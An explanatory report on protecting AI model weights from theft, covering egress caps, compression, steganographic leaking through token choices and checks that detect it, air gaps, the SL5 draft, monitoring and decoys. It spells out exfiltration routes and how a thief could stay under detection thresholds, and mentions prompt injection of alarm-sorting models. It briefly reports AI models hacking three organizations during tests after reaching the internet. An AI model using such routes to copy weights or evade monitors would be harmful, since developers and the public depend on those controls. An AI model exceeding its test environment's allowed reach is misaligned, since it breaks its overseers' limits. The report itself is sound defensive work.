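A byte is eight bits, so a 10-terabyte model is 80 trillion bits. Copying it out takes 22 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, about the speed of a fast home connection. It takes 93 days at 10 megabits per second and 2.5 years at 1 megabit per second.

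A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. Storing each 16-bit weight in four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer from 93 days to 23. Developers compress their own models about this much to run them cheaply, but they need the result to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 this way with little loss of quality.

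| Outbound rate | 10 TB, uncompressed | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 8 months | 58 days | 9 days |

The two right-hand columns are less certain than the others. Brown and colleagues did their main tests on small open models, and the ratios assume that the thief starts with 16-bit weights. A model already stored in four bits, as most of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is, can't be compressed as much. Even so, a developer that bases its cap on the uncompressed size of the file will overestimate how long a theft would take.

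Slowing a theft helps because each extra day gives the developer another chance to discover it, so an egress limit does little for a developer that isn't monitoring its network. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *p* is 1 percent (a figure chosen here for illustration), a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time, a 23-day theft 79 percent and a 6-day theft 94 percent.

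### Leaving room for customers

A company that sells access to a model has to let the answers leave the data center. If customers receive a million tokens per second and each token takes up 4 bytes, the answers need 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second. The company can't cap outgoing data below that rate without turning customers away. A thief who replaced all the answers with pieces of the weights could send out 10 terabytes in about 29 days.

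In practice, the cap has to be higher than average traffic because demand has peaks. If the company sets it at twice the average, a thief could use the spare half of the capacity to steal the weights in the same 29 days without displacing any answers to customers. Stealing them faster would interfere with those answers, which customers would probably notice.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guess that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text per day and that a leading model takes up about the same amount of space, so a cap at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by only one day. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and the daily text from each data center. These are rough estimates from public usage figures, and only the companies know the true numbers.

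An earlier essay, Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), was more optimistic. It suggested that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, because a company that expected to run the model much more than that would do better to spend more on training. At a million tokens per second, however, a model with 5 trillion parameters (10 terabytes at two bytes each) would generate 5 trillion tokens in 58 days. Greenblatt called the ratio of tokens to parameters the main uncertainty in his proposal.

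Developers can also compress the model's answers before they leave the data center. Greenblatt proposed putting one copy of a weaker model, one the developer can risk having stolen, inside the protected data center and another outside. Both copies predict each next token of the strong model's answer. The data center sends out only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outside copy is used with it to rebuild the exact text. When Rinberg and colleagues tried this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations, it shrank the text to 18 percent of its size, or 9 percent when they tuned the weaker model to the topic. At 9 percent, the traffic in the example falls from 32 megabits per second to about 3, and stealing the weights would take over ten months instead of 29 days.

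They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and then sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected side. But on harder test sets this fixed 7 to 38 percent of the problems the small model got wrong, so it isn't ready for customers.

A thief can cancel out these gains by compressing the weights. Shrinking them to a sixteenth of their size cuts the ten months to 20 days. An egress limit can delay theft from a public service by weeks or months, but it probably can't rule it out.

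### Tighter caps for internal models

A model that only the developer's staff use can have a much lower cap, because most of its output never needs to leave. Redwood Research suggests giving researchers computers in a neighboring data center, with limits on what leaves both buildings. If a model writes several drafts and keeps the best, or reasons at length before it answers, the discarded drafts and the reasoning can stay inside.

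People need only a small amount of data to read. If 1,000 researchers each read ten tokens per second around the clock, which is faster than most people can read, together they would need 0.32 megabits per second. Transferring 10 terabytes at that rate would take almost eight years.

Automated research makes it harder to limit outgoing data, since AI agents also exchange code, data and results with other systems. Thiergart and colleagues therefore recommend placing the systems that need large amounts of data next to the weights and summarizing results before they leave the data center. A strong model could also send out only a plan for an experiment and let weaker models elsewhere carry it out.

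### Software caps and hardware caps

A software cap is a rule in a router, firewall or cloud account that slows or blocks traffic above a set rate. Writing the rule takes minutes, but learning what traffic already leaves the network takes weeks or months, because backups, logs and researchers' downloads may share the same connections. A cap set without knowing about that traffic would interrupt it.

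Anyone who controls the router can remove a data-rate cap set in software. The developer can require two people to approve changes to the settings, but this doesn't stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the router. RAND notes that attackers exploit flaws in Fortinet's network products within days of the company releasing a patch.

A hardware cap uses equipment that can't send data faster than the limit. A developer could, for example, run all outbound traffic through a device built for the 10-megabit Ethernet of the early 1990s. An intruder on the network couldn't speed it up by changing a setting, because someone would have to replace the device in person. Greenblatt also suggests splitting the outgoing fiber-optic cable so that several independent devices can count the data. Some would come from unrelated manufacturers in case one contains a back door. These counters need no internet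 connection, only a screen that staff can read.

Slow network equipment is cheap, so a developer that owns its data center could probably install a slow outbound link within months. Closing every other route out, and moving the work that depended on those routes, would take longer.

Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit of this kind on the outbound link of each weight enclave. It should hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. They don't specify a rate, so the developer has to choose one that makes theft infeasibly slow for its model size and likely attackers. The developer also has to test regularly whether data can get out. They say the limit assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If that isn't true, the developer needs other controls.

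The developer has to set one limit on the combined transfer rate from all copies of a model, because a thief can steal from several at once. A thief who breaks into ten enclaves, each limited to 10 megabits per second, can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 9 days instead of 93.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, which don't cover attacks by states that target the company. When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, its security systems can block the traffic. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to take the weights undetected. It also said the work had required it to understand and govern how data leaves its internal systems, and that this had improved its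 ability to detect intruders.

Anthropic's announcement did not include the rate limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It does show that a large AI company can run some form of egress limit while serving customers.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the server can hide stolen data inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For example, when a sentence could continue equally well with "big" or "large", the server sends "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer reads off the bits. The text looks normal, and the total traffic doesn't change.

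*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to catch this. A model chooses between plausible tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should nearly always choose the same tokens. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample of the answers to see whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because the trusted server can process the whole answer in one pass instead of token by token.

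The match isn't perfect even when nobody is stealing data. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were close enough for this to happen. These tokens are the main place a thief can still hide data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, checking cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. At 200 times slower, the 29 days in the customer example become 16 years, or one year if the thief compresses the weights to one-sixteenth of their size.

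This result assumes that the checking server and the log are secure and that the thief cannot predict which answers the developer will check. It also assumes that the thief has no other way to send data out, such as through the exact timing of messages.

False alarms are a practical problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one harmless mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of answers, depending on the model. When they raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier paper's single-token rule classed as dangerous, at least 98 percent of 250-answer streams without exfiltration triggered it.

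Their alternative is a running score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. The score rises when answers contain suspicious mismatches more often than honest traffic does, and falls when they don't. Mismatches count for more when the choice between tokens wasn't close, because rounding rarely explains those mismatches. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitoring lasts, if later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to calibrate the score.

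They tested the score on four open models. When the thief didn't know the seed, the alarm went off every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where the choice between tokens was close. On one model, the score detected such a thief at 0.026 bits per token. On another, it did not detect a thief who sent 0.030 bits per token for 250 answers, the highest rate they tried on that model.

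At a million tokens per second and 0.030 bits per token, a thief would need more than 80 years to extract 10 terabytes, or about ten months with 100-fold compression. Output checking therefore makes stealing a large model much harder, but it does little to protect small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key.

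### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND recorded a "heated debate" among its experts over limits on the output of systems with access to the weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and could be imposed without significantly restricting legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND didn't say how many experts took each side or what reasons they gave.

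By this arithmetic, both could be right about different systems. If a research model's output stays mostly inside the data center, a cap can delay theft for years while hardly affecting users. A cap alone does little to protect a popular chatbot whose text output adds up to the size of its weights every day or so. Redwood Research's essay also falls between the two camps. Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that limits would be a useful line of defense even without such a guarantee.

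Anthropic's experience since then suggests that a limit doesn't have to do severe harm, but it doesn't show how low a public service can set one. A developer could find out by measuring its outbound traffic for a few weeks and comparing it with the compressed size of its models.

### What a cap does not stop

A person who carries a 10-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 133 gigabits per second. An egress limit therefore also needs physical controls. Redwood Research proposes a building with a single entrance, where staff work in groups and guards search everyone who leaves. RAND's SL4 bans unauthorized devices, and SL5 adds routine equipment inspections and transfer rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Banning devices is quick, but scanners and a single entrance may require construction.

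A patient thief can stay under the cap on outgoing data by copying the weights slowly over several months. The model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete, and even a nearly complete copy is worth far less than a full one. The developer can make slow copying harder by regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, the small units it is built from. Shuffling doesn't affect the model's answers as long as each neuron's connections move with it, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together unless the thief works out how to realign them.

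Limiting outgoing bandwidth protects small models less than large ones, because they take less time to send. A 100-gigabyte model can leave through a 10-megabit-per-second link in 22 hours, the same time a 10-terabyte model needs at 1 gigabit per second. Small versions made by distillation can keep much of a large model's ability, so a thief with enough control inside the data center could make one and send that out instead. Companies also often adapt a public model by training a small add-on file, which can be valuable too. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a 100-megabyte add-on could leave in 2.4 hours through a link that carries only 1 gigabyte per day.

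An intruder who can't remove the weights may still run the model on the developer's machines, without the usual monitoring. This is less damaging than losing the weights, because the developer can cut off the intruder's access after discovering it.

**Links between training sites.** Developers may train one model across several data centers, which must then exchange large updates. Two sites that exchange 10 terabytes once a day need a link of nearly 1 gigabit per second, which is fast enough for a thief to take the whole model in a day. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep each weight enclave within one facility and ban direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the capped link would have to travel on encrypted drives under guard. They acknowledge that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, or limit it to something like a daily exchange of drives.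 They also leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against the most capable states, even if the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

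## Segmenting and air-gapping training clusters

An egress limit works only on the routes out of a data center that the developer knows about. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls passage between them, which leaves fewer routes to watch. It also puts a barrier between the weights and an intruder who has broken into a less important system, such as email. An air gap goes furthest by leaving the system with no network connection to the outside world.

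### Five steps toward isolation

The least disruptive step is to separate office systems, such as email, payroll and sales software, from the clusters that train and run models. Staff then reach a cluster only through a few guarded machines that require a separate login. The developer has to separate accounts as well as networks, because an intruder who steals an administrator password that works on both sides can cross over.

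The next step is to isolate the management network. Most servers contain a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system has crashed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this processor can also install firmware and change how the server starts. It cites known flaws that let attackers take over the processor remotely and then enter the server. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends isolating the management network in the near term. It puts this network in "Tier-0", the most sensitive class, because a break-in there can spread across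 a whole cluster.

A developer can then put only the systems that load the weights in a separate network zone and have everything else send requests to those systems. A basic version needs only firewalls, existing servers, and the tools that the developer has to rewrite anyway to restrict access to the weights.

A one-way gateway, often called a data diode, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no change of settings can make data flow back. It suits incoming training data and software updates, but it requires special software, because ordinary transfer software waits for confirmation that a file has arrived, and no confirmation can return. To let a model's answers out, the developer also needs a filtered gateway, which inspects each message and passes only permitted kinds. According to the US government's catalog of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues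 reproduce in their draft, the strongest filters are generally not available off the shelf.

With a full air gap, only people and physical media cross the boundary. Disconnecting a small research room takes a day, but air-gapping a training cluster takes far longer because it needs its own login system, software library, monitoring and support staff inside the boundary.

The published guidance gives no lead times for these steps, so the ranges below are rough estimates based on the work involved. The last column gives the reasoning or source for each estimate.

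| Step | What can still cross | Estimated lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate office systems from clusters | Logins through a few guarded machines | 1 to 3 months | Mostly changes to accounts and settings |
| Isolate the management network | Commands from a few administrators' machines | 1 to 6 months | The Foundation for American Innovation calls it near-term, without a figure |
| Separate zone for the weights | Requests, answers and approved code | 6 to 12 months | Teams have to rewrite their tools |
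| One-way or filtered gateway | Incoming data; inspected answers | 6 to 18 months | One-way devices are on sale, but the strongest filters generally are not |
| Full air gap for training and research | People and physical media | 2 to 5 years | The SL5 Task Force's 2028–2029 target; RAND's example of five years |

Almost any developer can take the first two steps quickly. A basic weight zone is probably quick to set up too, although the stricter version in the SL5 draft takes years.

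### What existing standards miss

Segmentation works well for separating a training cluster from other networks, but poorly inside the cluster. In an office network, most of the traffic worth inspecting goes in or out, so a firewall at the edge can inspect it. In a training cluster, thousands of chips constantly exchange data at very high speed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the fabric that connects the chips has no points where a security device could inspect or block this traffic. An intruder who gets onto the fabric therefore faces few further barriers, so the developer has to put its strongest boundary around the whole cluster.

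The think tank compared widely used standards, including NIST's control catalog and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train leading models. It found many of the controls still essential, but none of the standards was designed for this setting. They don't reflect that checkpoints, which training software saves in case of failure, are portable copies of the model. They also lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft. Developers must therefore either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data center or invent their own controls. The think tank recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's catalog, which is how Thiergart and colleagues built their draft a month later.

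NIST's own draft, which appeared in July 2026, is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones:

- the computing zone, where chips train and run models
- the storage zone, which holds training data and models
- the management zone, from which administrators control the machines
- the access zone, which handles everything that comes from or goes to outside networks

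The access zone is the most exposed. It contains the gateway that receives customers' requests and the machines that move data between outside storage and the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson want developers to monitor the gateway closely, and they note that some high-security data centers could also limit how fast data moves through it. They also recommend checking every request, even those from inside the network ("zero trust"), which limits what an intruder can do after crossing a boundary.

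The NIST draft describes the problem more than it explains how to solve it. It mentions air gaps only as a measure developers sometimes need to keep training data clean and legally compliant. It leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a separate project, and it says there are no established standards for AI data center security. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that the guidance is voluntary but could end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The comment period closed on September 25, 2026, and developers segmenting their clusters now have no finished standard to follow.

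### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion at Anthropic partly tested how well the company had separated its office systems from its models. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, used AI agents to probe Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) identifies these as sales, human resources and IT systems. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the *Washington Post*'s original story, says the agents could see meeting records, salaries, job offers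 and Slack conversations about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said Cathedral had attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success before turning to the third-party tools. The researchers saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to its statement in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

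In a draft report, Cathedral described a serious mismatch between what attackers can now do and how well companies protect America's most sensitive technology. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organizations. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with third-party applications, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

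The result is consistent with a company keeping its weights well separated from its business systems. But it is weak evidence that the separation would hold, because the published accounts don't say whether the agents tried to get from those systems to the clusters. Cathedral had a reason to stop early, since it was working under a bounty program's rules. A state agency could have stayed for months and looked for an administrator whose account worked on both the business systems and the clusters. The third-party tools may also run on their suppliers' servers, in which case breaking into them would not have put the agents on Anthropic's network.

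The intrusion does show that a thief can find a lot to use outside the separated clusters. Salaries and internal messages can help a foreign agency work out who handles the weights and who might accept a bribe. Thieves can also combine small leaks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the people who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission in April found it by combining a contractor's login with details from a data breach at the recruiting startup Mercor. Conversations about advanced models may also contain algorithmic insights, which a thief can use without reaching a cluster.

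### The SL5 draft's two networks

Thiergart and colleagues propose one isolated network inside another. The outer one, which they call the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other external network. The developer trains its most sensitive models there and uses them for its own research. The network may cover several data centers and offices, but every access point must be in a specially hardened area.

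The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves. Each enclave is confined to one building and has no direct link to any other enclave. Requests and approved code can go in, and answers can come out over the capped link.

Splitting the network this way lets research continue at a reasonable speed. A model in an enclave sends out a plan for an experiment, and another system in the outer network writes the code and runs it in a sandbox with few privileges. The results then go back to the enclave. Nobody has to review every line of code first, because it runs outside the enclave that holds the weights.

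Inside an enclave, only tested and signed programs on an approved list can run, so a researcher who wants to know why one layer of a model misbehaves can't open a session and experiment. She has to write a diagnostic program outside, test it on a less sensitive model, submit it for approval and wait for the output. If the output raises another question, she has to repeat the process. This could turn an afternoon's work into a week's, so developers will want a set of approved diagnostic tools ready before they move their work into the enclave.

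Thiergart and colleagues warn that even if every program is signed, an attacker could run several harmless, approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. They suggest approving whole sequences of operations, or combining the operations into larger programs that a reviewer can check as a unit.

The draft requires links between sites to use two encryption devices from different suppliers, with the second encrypting the output of the first. An attacker therefore can't read the traffic by exploiting a flaw or back door in only one device. The US National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two". The devices should also block traffic when they fail. The task force has yet to work out how a developer can keep spares available without weakening that protection.

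The outer network is air-gapped in a looser sense than a network inside a single locked room. It doesn't connect to anyone else's network, but its traffic travels between buildings, where its isolation depends on encryption. An enclave isn't completely isolated either, because it keeps a narrow connection to the outer network.

Another open question is whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer strongly affects lead time, because a developer can set aside a rack within months, while a new building takes years.

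### Training across several sites

Developers spread training over several sites because one site may not have enough power or cooling for the largest runs. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables to train one model across them in nearly real time. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such connections.

The SL5 draft would rule out training a model across several sites, because conventional training requires the sites to combine their results after every step. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and each site must send a 10-terabyte update, about the size of the model (both figures are invented). The link would have to carry 4 terabits per second, 400,000 times the speed of a 10-megabit link. A bandwidth cap high enough to allow this traffic would also let a thief copy the whole model in 20 seconds.

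The draft requires encrypted drives for large transfers, which hold plenty of data but travel slowly. If a courier makes one trip per day, the sites exchange updates once every 4,320 steps instead of after every step. Their copies of the model would diverge between trips, and merging them might lose much of what each had learned.

Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, could tolerate the delay better. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Each site could spend most of the day generating and scoring attempts without constant contact with the others. Thiergart and colleagues mention this possibility, with drives exchanged daily, but call it speculative. Until someone shows that it works, a developer that follows the draft should expect to fit its largest training runs into one building, which makes the choice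 of site an early and expensive decision.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

Attackers have usually crossed air gaps on removable drives. *Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 paper by the security company ESET, examined 17 sets of malware built to attack isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. In 2010, William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, disclosed that an infected flash drive in a military laptop had let malware spread to classified networks in 2008. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, also spread partly on USB drives.

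USB drives can carry data both into and out of an isolated computer. ESET reported in 2024 that a group it calls GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. The group first infected a computer with an internet connection. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malicious software copied itself to the drive, and from there to an isolated computer. It then saved information from the isolated computer to the drive, and the attackers received that information the next time someone used the drive on the connected computer.

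Spies in such cases usually want documents, which fit easily on any drive. Stealing weights requires a drive that holds terabytes, which a guard is more likely to question. But a developer that follows the SL5 draft will move such drives routinely, which makes them an obvious target. The developer can make a stolen drive useless to the thief by encrypting the data inside the enclave so that only the destination enclave can decrypt it. It can also prevent any drive that brings in outside data from leaving.

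A supposedly isolated system sometimes has a connection that nobody noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection available, the company explained in Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies*.

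These tests did not involve an air gap. In CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argued that AI agents like these need a true air gap. An air gap helps only if someone checks that it works. The earliest incident dated from April, so the mistake went unnoticed for about three months. A developer can catch this kind of error in minutes by trying to reach the internet from inside the supposedly isolated system, and should repeat the test after every network change.

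### What an air gap costs

An air gap is most limiting when a developer wants to sell access to the model behind it. The public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network, so the developer has to keep a second copy of the weights outside it to serve customers, and a thief would target that copy. The air gap protects a model well while the developer uses it only internally, but much less after release, although it still protects unreleased successors.

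Bringing in data also becomes slower. Under the SL5 draft, everything from outside must first pass through a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. People review all, or at least a sample, of what the screening software flags. The developer also records which version of the software checked each item, so that it can recheck old data when the software improves. The delay is usually acceptable for training data, but not for models that look up current documents before they answer or for AI agents that search the web or download software. Inside an air gap, these models and agents can use only copies that someone has already brought in.

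Software updates follow the same route. If the developer imports updates once a day and takes two days to test and sign them, a server inside could run with a known flaw for up to three days longer than one that installs updates immediately. The air gap stops outsiders from reaching the flaw directly, but an insider or an infected drive could still exploit it. Such delays now give attackers more opportunity because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack has fallen sharply since 2018. AI also finds new flaws quickly. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KIRO 7, that Anthropic's Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during an authorized test, though it did not necessarily exploit them in that time.

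Air-gapping a cluster also makes repairs more work. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly. Suppliers can't diagnose faults remotely, so their technicians have to come on site, escorted if they lack the required vetting. Every replacement part needs checking on the way in, and the developer has to wipe or destroy any failed part that may hold data.

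Separating office systems and isolating the management network avoid nearly all of these drawbacks, because customers' requests, training data and software updates can keep using their existing routes. A developer can make both changes while it decides which models, if any, are worth air-gapping.

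## Monitoring for intruders and repairing software with AI

Segmentation and egress limits slow an intruder, which helps only if the developer notices the intrusion in time. A developer can keep some intruders out by repairing the software flaws they would use. AI now speeds up that repair, but it also helps attackers find and exploit the same flaws.

### From log entry to locked account

Monitoring involves six tasks. The developer records every contact with the weights, stores the records where an intruder can't alter them, learns what normal use looks like, raises an alert when something unusual happens, investigates the alert, and cuts off access. A theft can go unnoticed if any of these fails.

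A useful log entry records the account, device, program, file, time and amount of data read. Storage systems and cloud platforms can usually produce such entries, so an administrator can switch on most of the logging in days. Some older tools read files without leaving a record, and finding these gaps takes weeks.

An intruder who becomes an administrator on a server can delete its logs. Each server should therefore send its log entries straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The people who run that system should have no accounts on the servers it monitors, and the people who run the servers should have no accounts on that system. The log needs little storage if it covers only the weights. A million entries per day at one kilobyte each (both invented figures) would take up 1 gigabyte per day, so 18 months of records would take up less space than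 one copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A monitoring system takes roughly one to three months to learn what is normal, because some legitimate jobs run only once a month or at the end of a training run. If an intruder is already inside when this period starts, the system may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. Searching for existing intruders first reduces this risk.

Investigators sometimes leave an intruder active while they find every account and machine the intruder controls. This is dangerous when the intruder is after the weights, because they may be copied in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to block the route to the weights immediately and then investigate the rest of the network.

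Some of this work has to happen without waiting for a person. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median time had fallen to 22 seconds.

### How long intruders stay undetected

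In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs at the targeted companies.

In 122 days, a spy could send 10 terabytes through a 10-megabit link, even uncompressed, with four weeks to spare.

These figures describe Mandiant's cases, which came from more than 16 industries, so they are only a rough guide to AI companies. A developer with good monitoring should do better than the typical victim. But the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true median duration for spies is probably longer. In 52 percent of the cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, the organization found the first evidence itself. In the rest, it first heard of the break-in from someone else.

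The worst break-ins lasted much longer. Mandiant found that intruders using a back door called BRICKSTORM had stayed for nearly 400 days. They installed it on network appliances, such as routers and remote-login devices, which can't run ordinary monitoring software. The malware ran in memory and survived restarts. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days, so when they discovered the intruders, they could no longer tell how the break-in had started or how far it had spread. Kutscher recommends keeping logs much longer and sending those from network devices to central storage. A developer can do both in weeks.

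Building a team that can recognize such an intruder takes far longer. A state agency may log in with a real employee's password and use only the tools already on the machine, so no single log entry looks wrong. An analyst has to notice, for example, that a router has started capturing traffic when no engineer configured it to. People learn this mostly by working on real cases, many of which governments keep secret. A developer can contract an outside response firm within weeks, but recruiting its own team and teaching it how the company's researchers normally work probably takes one to three years.

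Government help could shorten that. In the policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the US National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centers, which could then opt in to the agency's threat detection. The agency knows techniques that a private team may never have seen.

### A thousand false alarms for one real theft

When thefts are rare, even accurate detection software raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a developer logs 1 million actions per day, one of which is a step in a theft. The software always flags that step, but it also flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions. It therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms and one true one per day, so any given alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

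If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller team would start closing alarms without reading them properly.

The developer can make the monitoring software less sensitive, but it will then miss more thefts. Narrower interfaces work better because they reduce the number of actions that involve the weights. If researchers run models through reviewed functions and only a few approved programs can open the weight files, there may be 10,000 such actions per day instead of a million. Those actions are also more alike, so the software can spot an unusual one with fewer mistakes.

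| Arrangement | Actions per day | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| Broad access, less sensitive software | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 17 hours |
| Narrow interfaces | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 minutes |
| Narrow interfaces, more uniform actions | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 10 minutes |

The developer can let the software suspend accounts automatically if it raises only one false alarm per day, because one researcher would have to wait for a colleague to restore access. At 1,000 false alarms per day, automatic suspension would stop the company from working.

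Another way to cut the number of alarms is to investigate only when the same account sets off several, since a theft takes more than one step. Suppose the million actions come from 2,000 accounts, so each account produces a false alarm every other day on average. If false alarms are independent, only about one account every three days will have five or more in a single day by chance. In practice they cluster, for instance when someone starts a new project, so the true number would be higher. A patient thief can also stay below the threshold by taking one step per week.

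AI models can read alarms faster than analysts, and AI developers have plenty of models available. But intruders can influence some of the text in logs, such as file names and the justifications on access requests, and could use it to give the model instructions (prompt injection). Letting a model sort alarms by urgency is therefore safer than letting it close them.

### Decoys and red teams

A decoy file avoids most false alarms. The developer fills a large file with random numbers, gives it a name that suggests an unreleased model, and leaves it where an intruder would look. No employee has a reason to open it, so almost any access is suspicious. The exceptions are backup programs and the developer's own searches for stray copies, which the alarm has to ignore. Fake passwords work similarly, alerting the developer when someone tries to use one.

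Setting up decoys takes days. They catch intruders who are exploring but are less useful against an insider who already knows where the real files are. They also work outside a company's own network. In October 2026, decoy servers that Amazon runs on the internet recorded attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by 70 percent of websites, 12 hours before a fix came out. Ezra and Zhang (2026) relay this finding in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the investment firm a16z.

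RAND wants developers to hire outside experts, known as a red team, to act as mock attackers. If only a few executives know about the exercise, it tests the whole process from logging activity to locking an account. The most useful result is a timeline of the team's steps that shows which ones raised an alert and how long the defenders took to respond. Cathedral's intrusion, which Anthropic says it partly detected, served as a limited test of this kind.

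A developer can arrange a first red-team exercise within a month or two, but needs many exercises to estimate reliably how often its defenders catch attacks. If they catch the red team ten times out of ten, they could still be missing up to 26 percent of such attacks (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). A red team also works for only weeks and obeys the law, so it can't bribe employees, tap cables or wait a year. A good result is therefore better evidence that the defenders would catch criminals than that they would catch a state.

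### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

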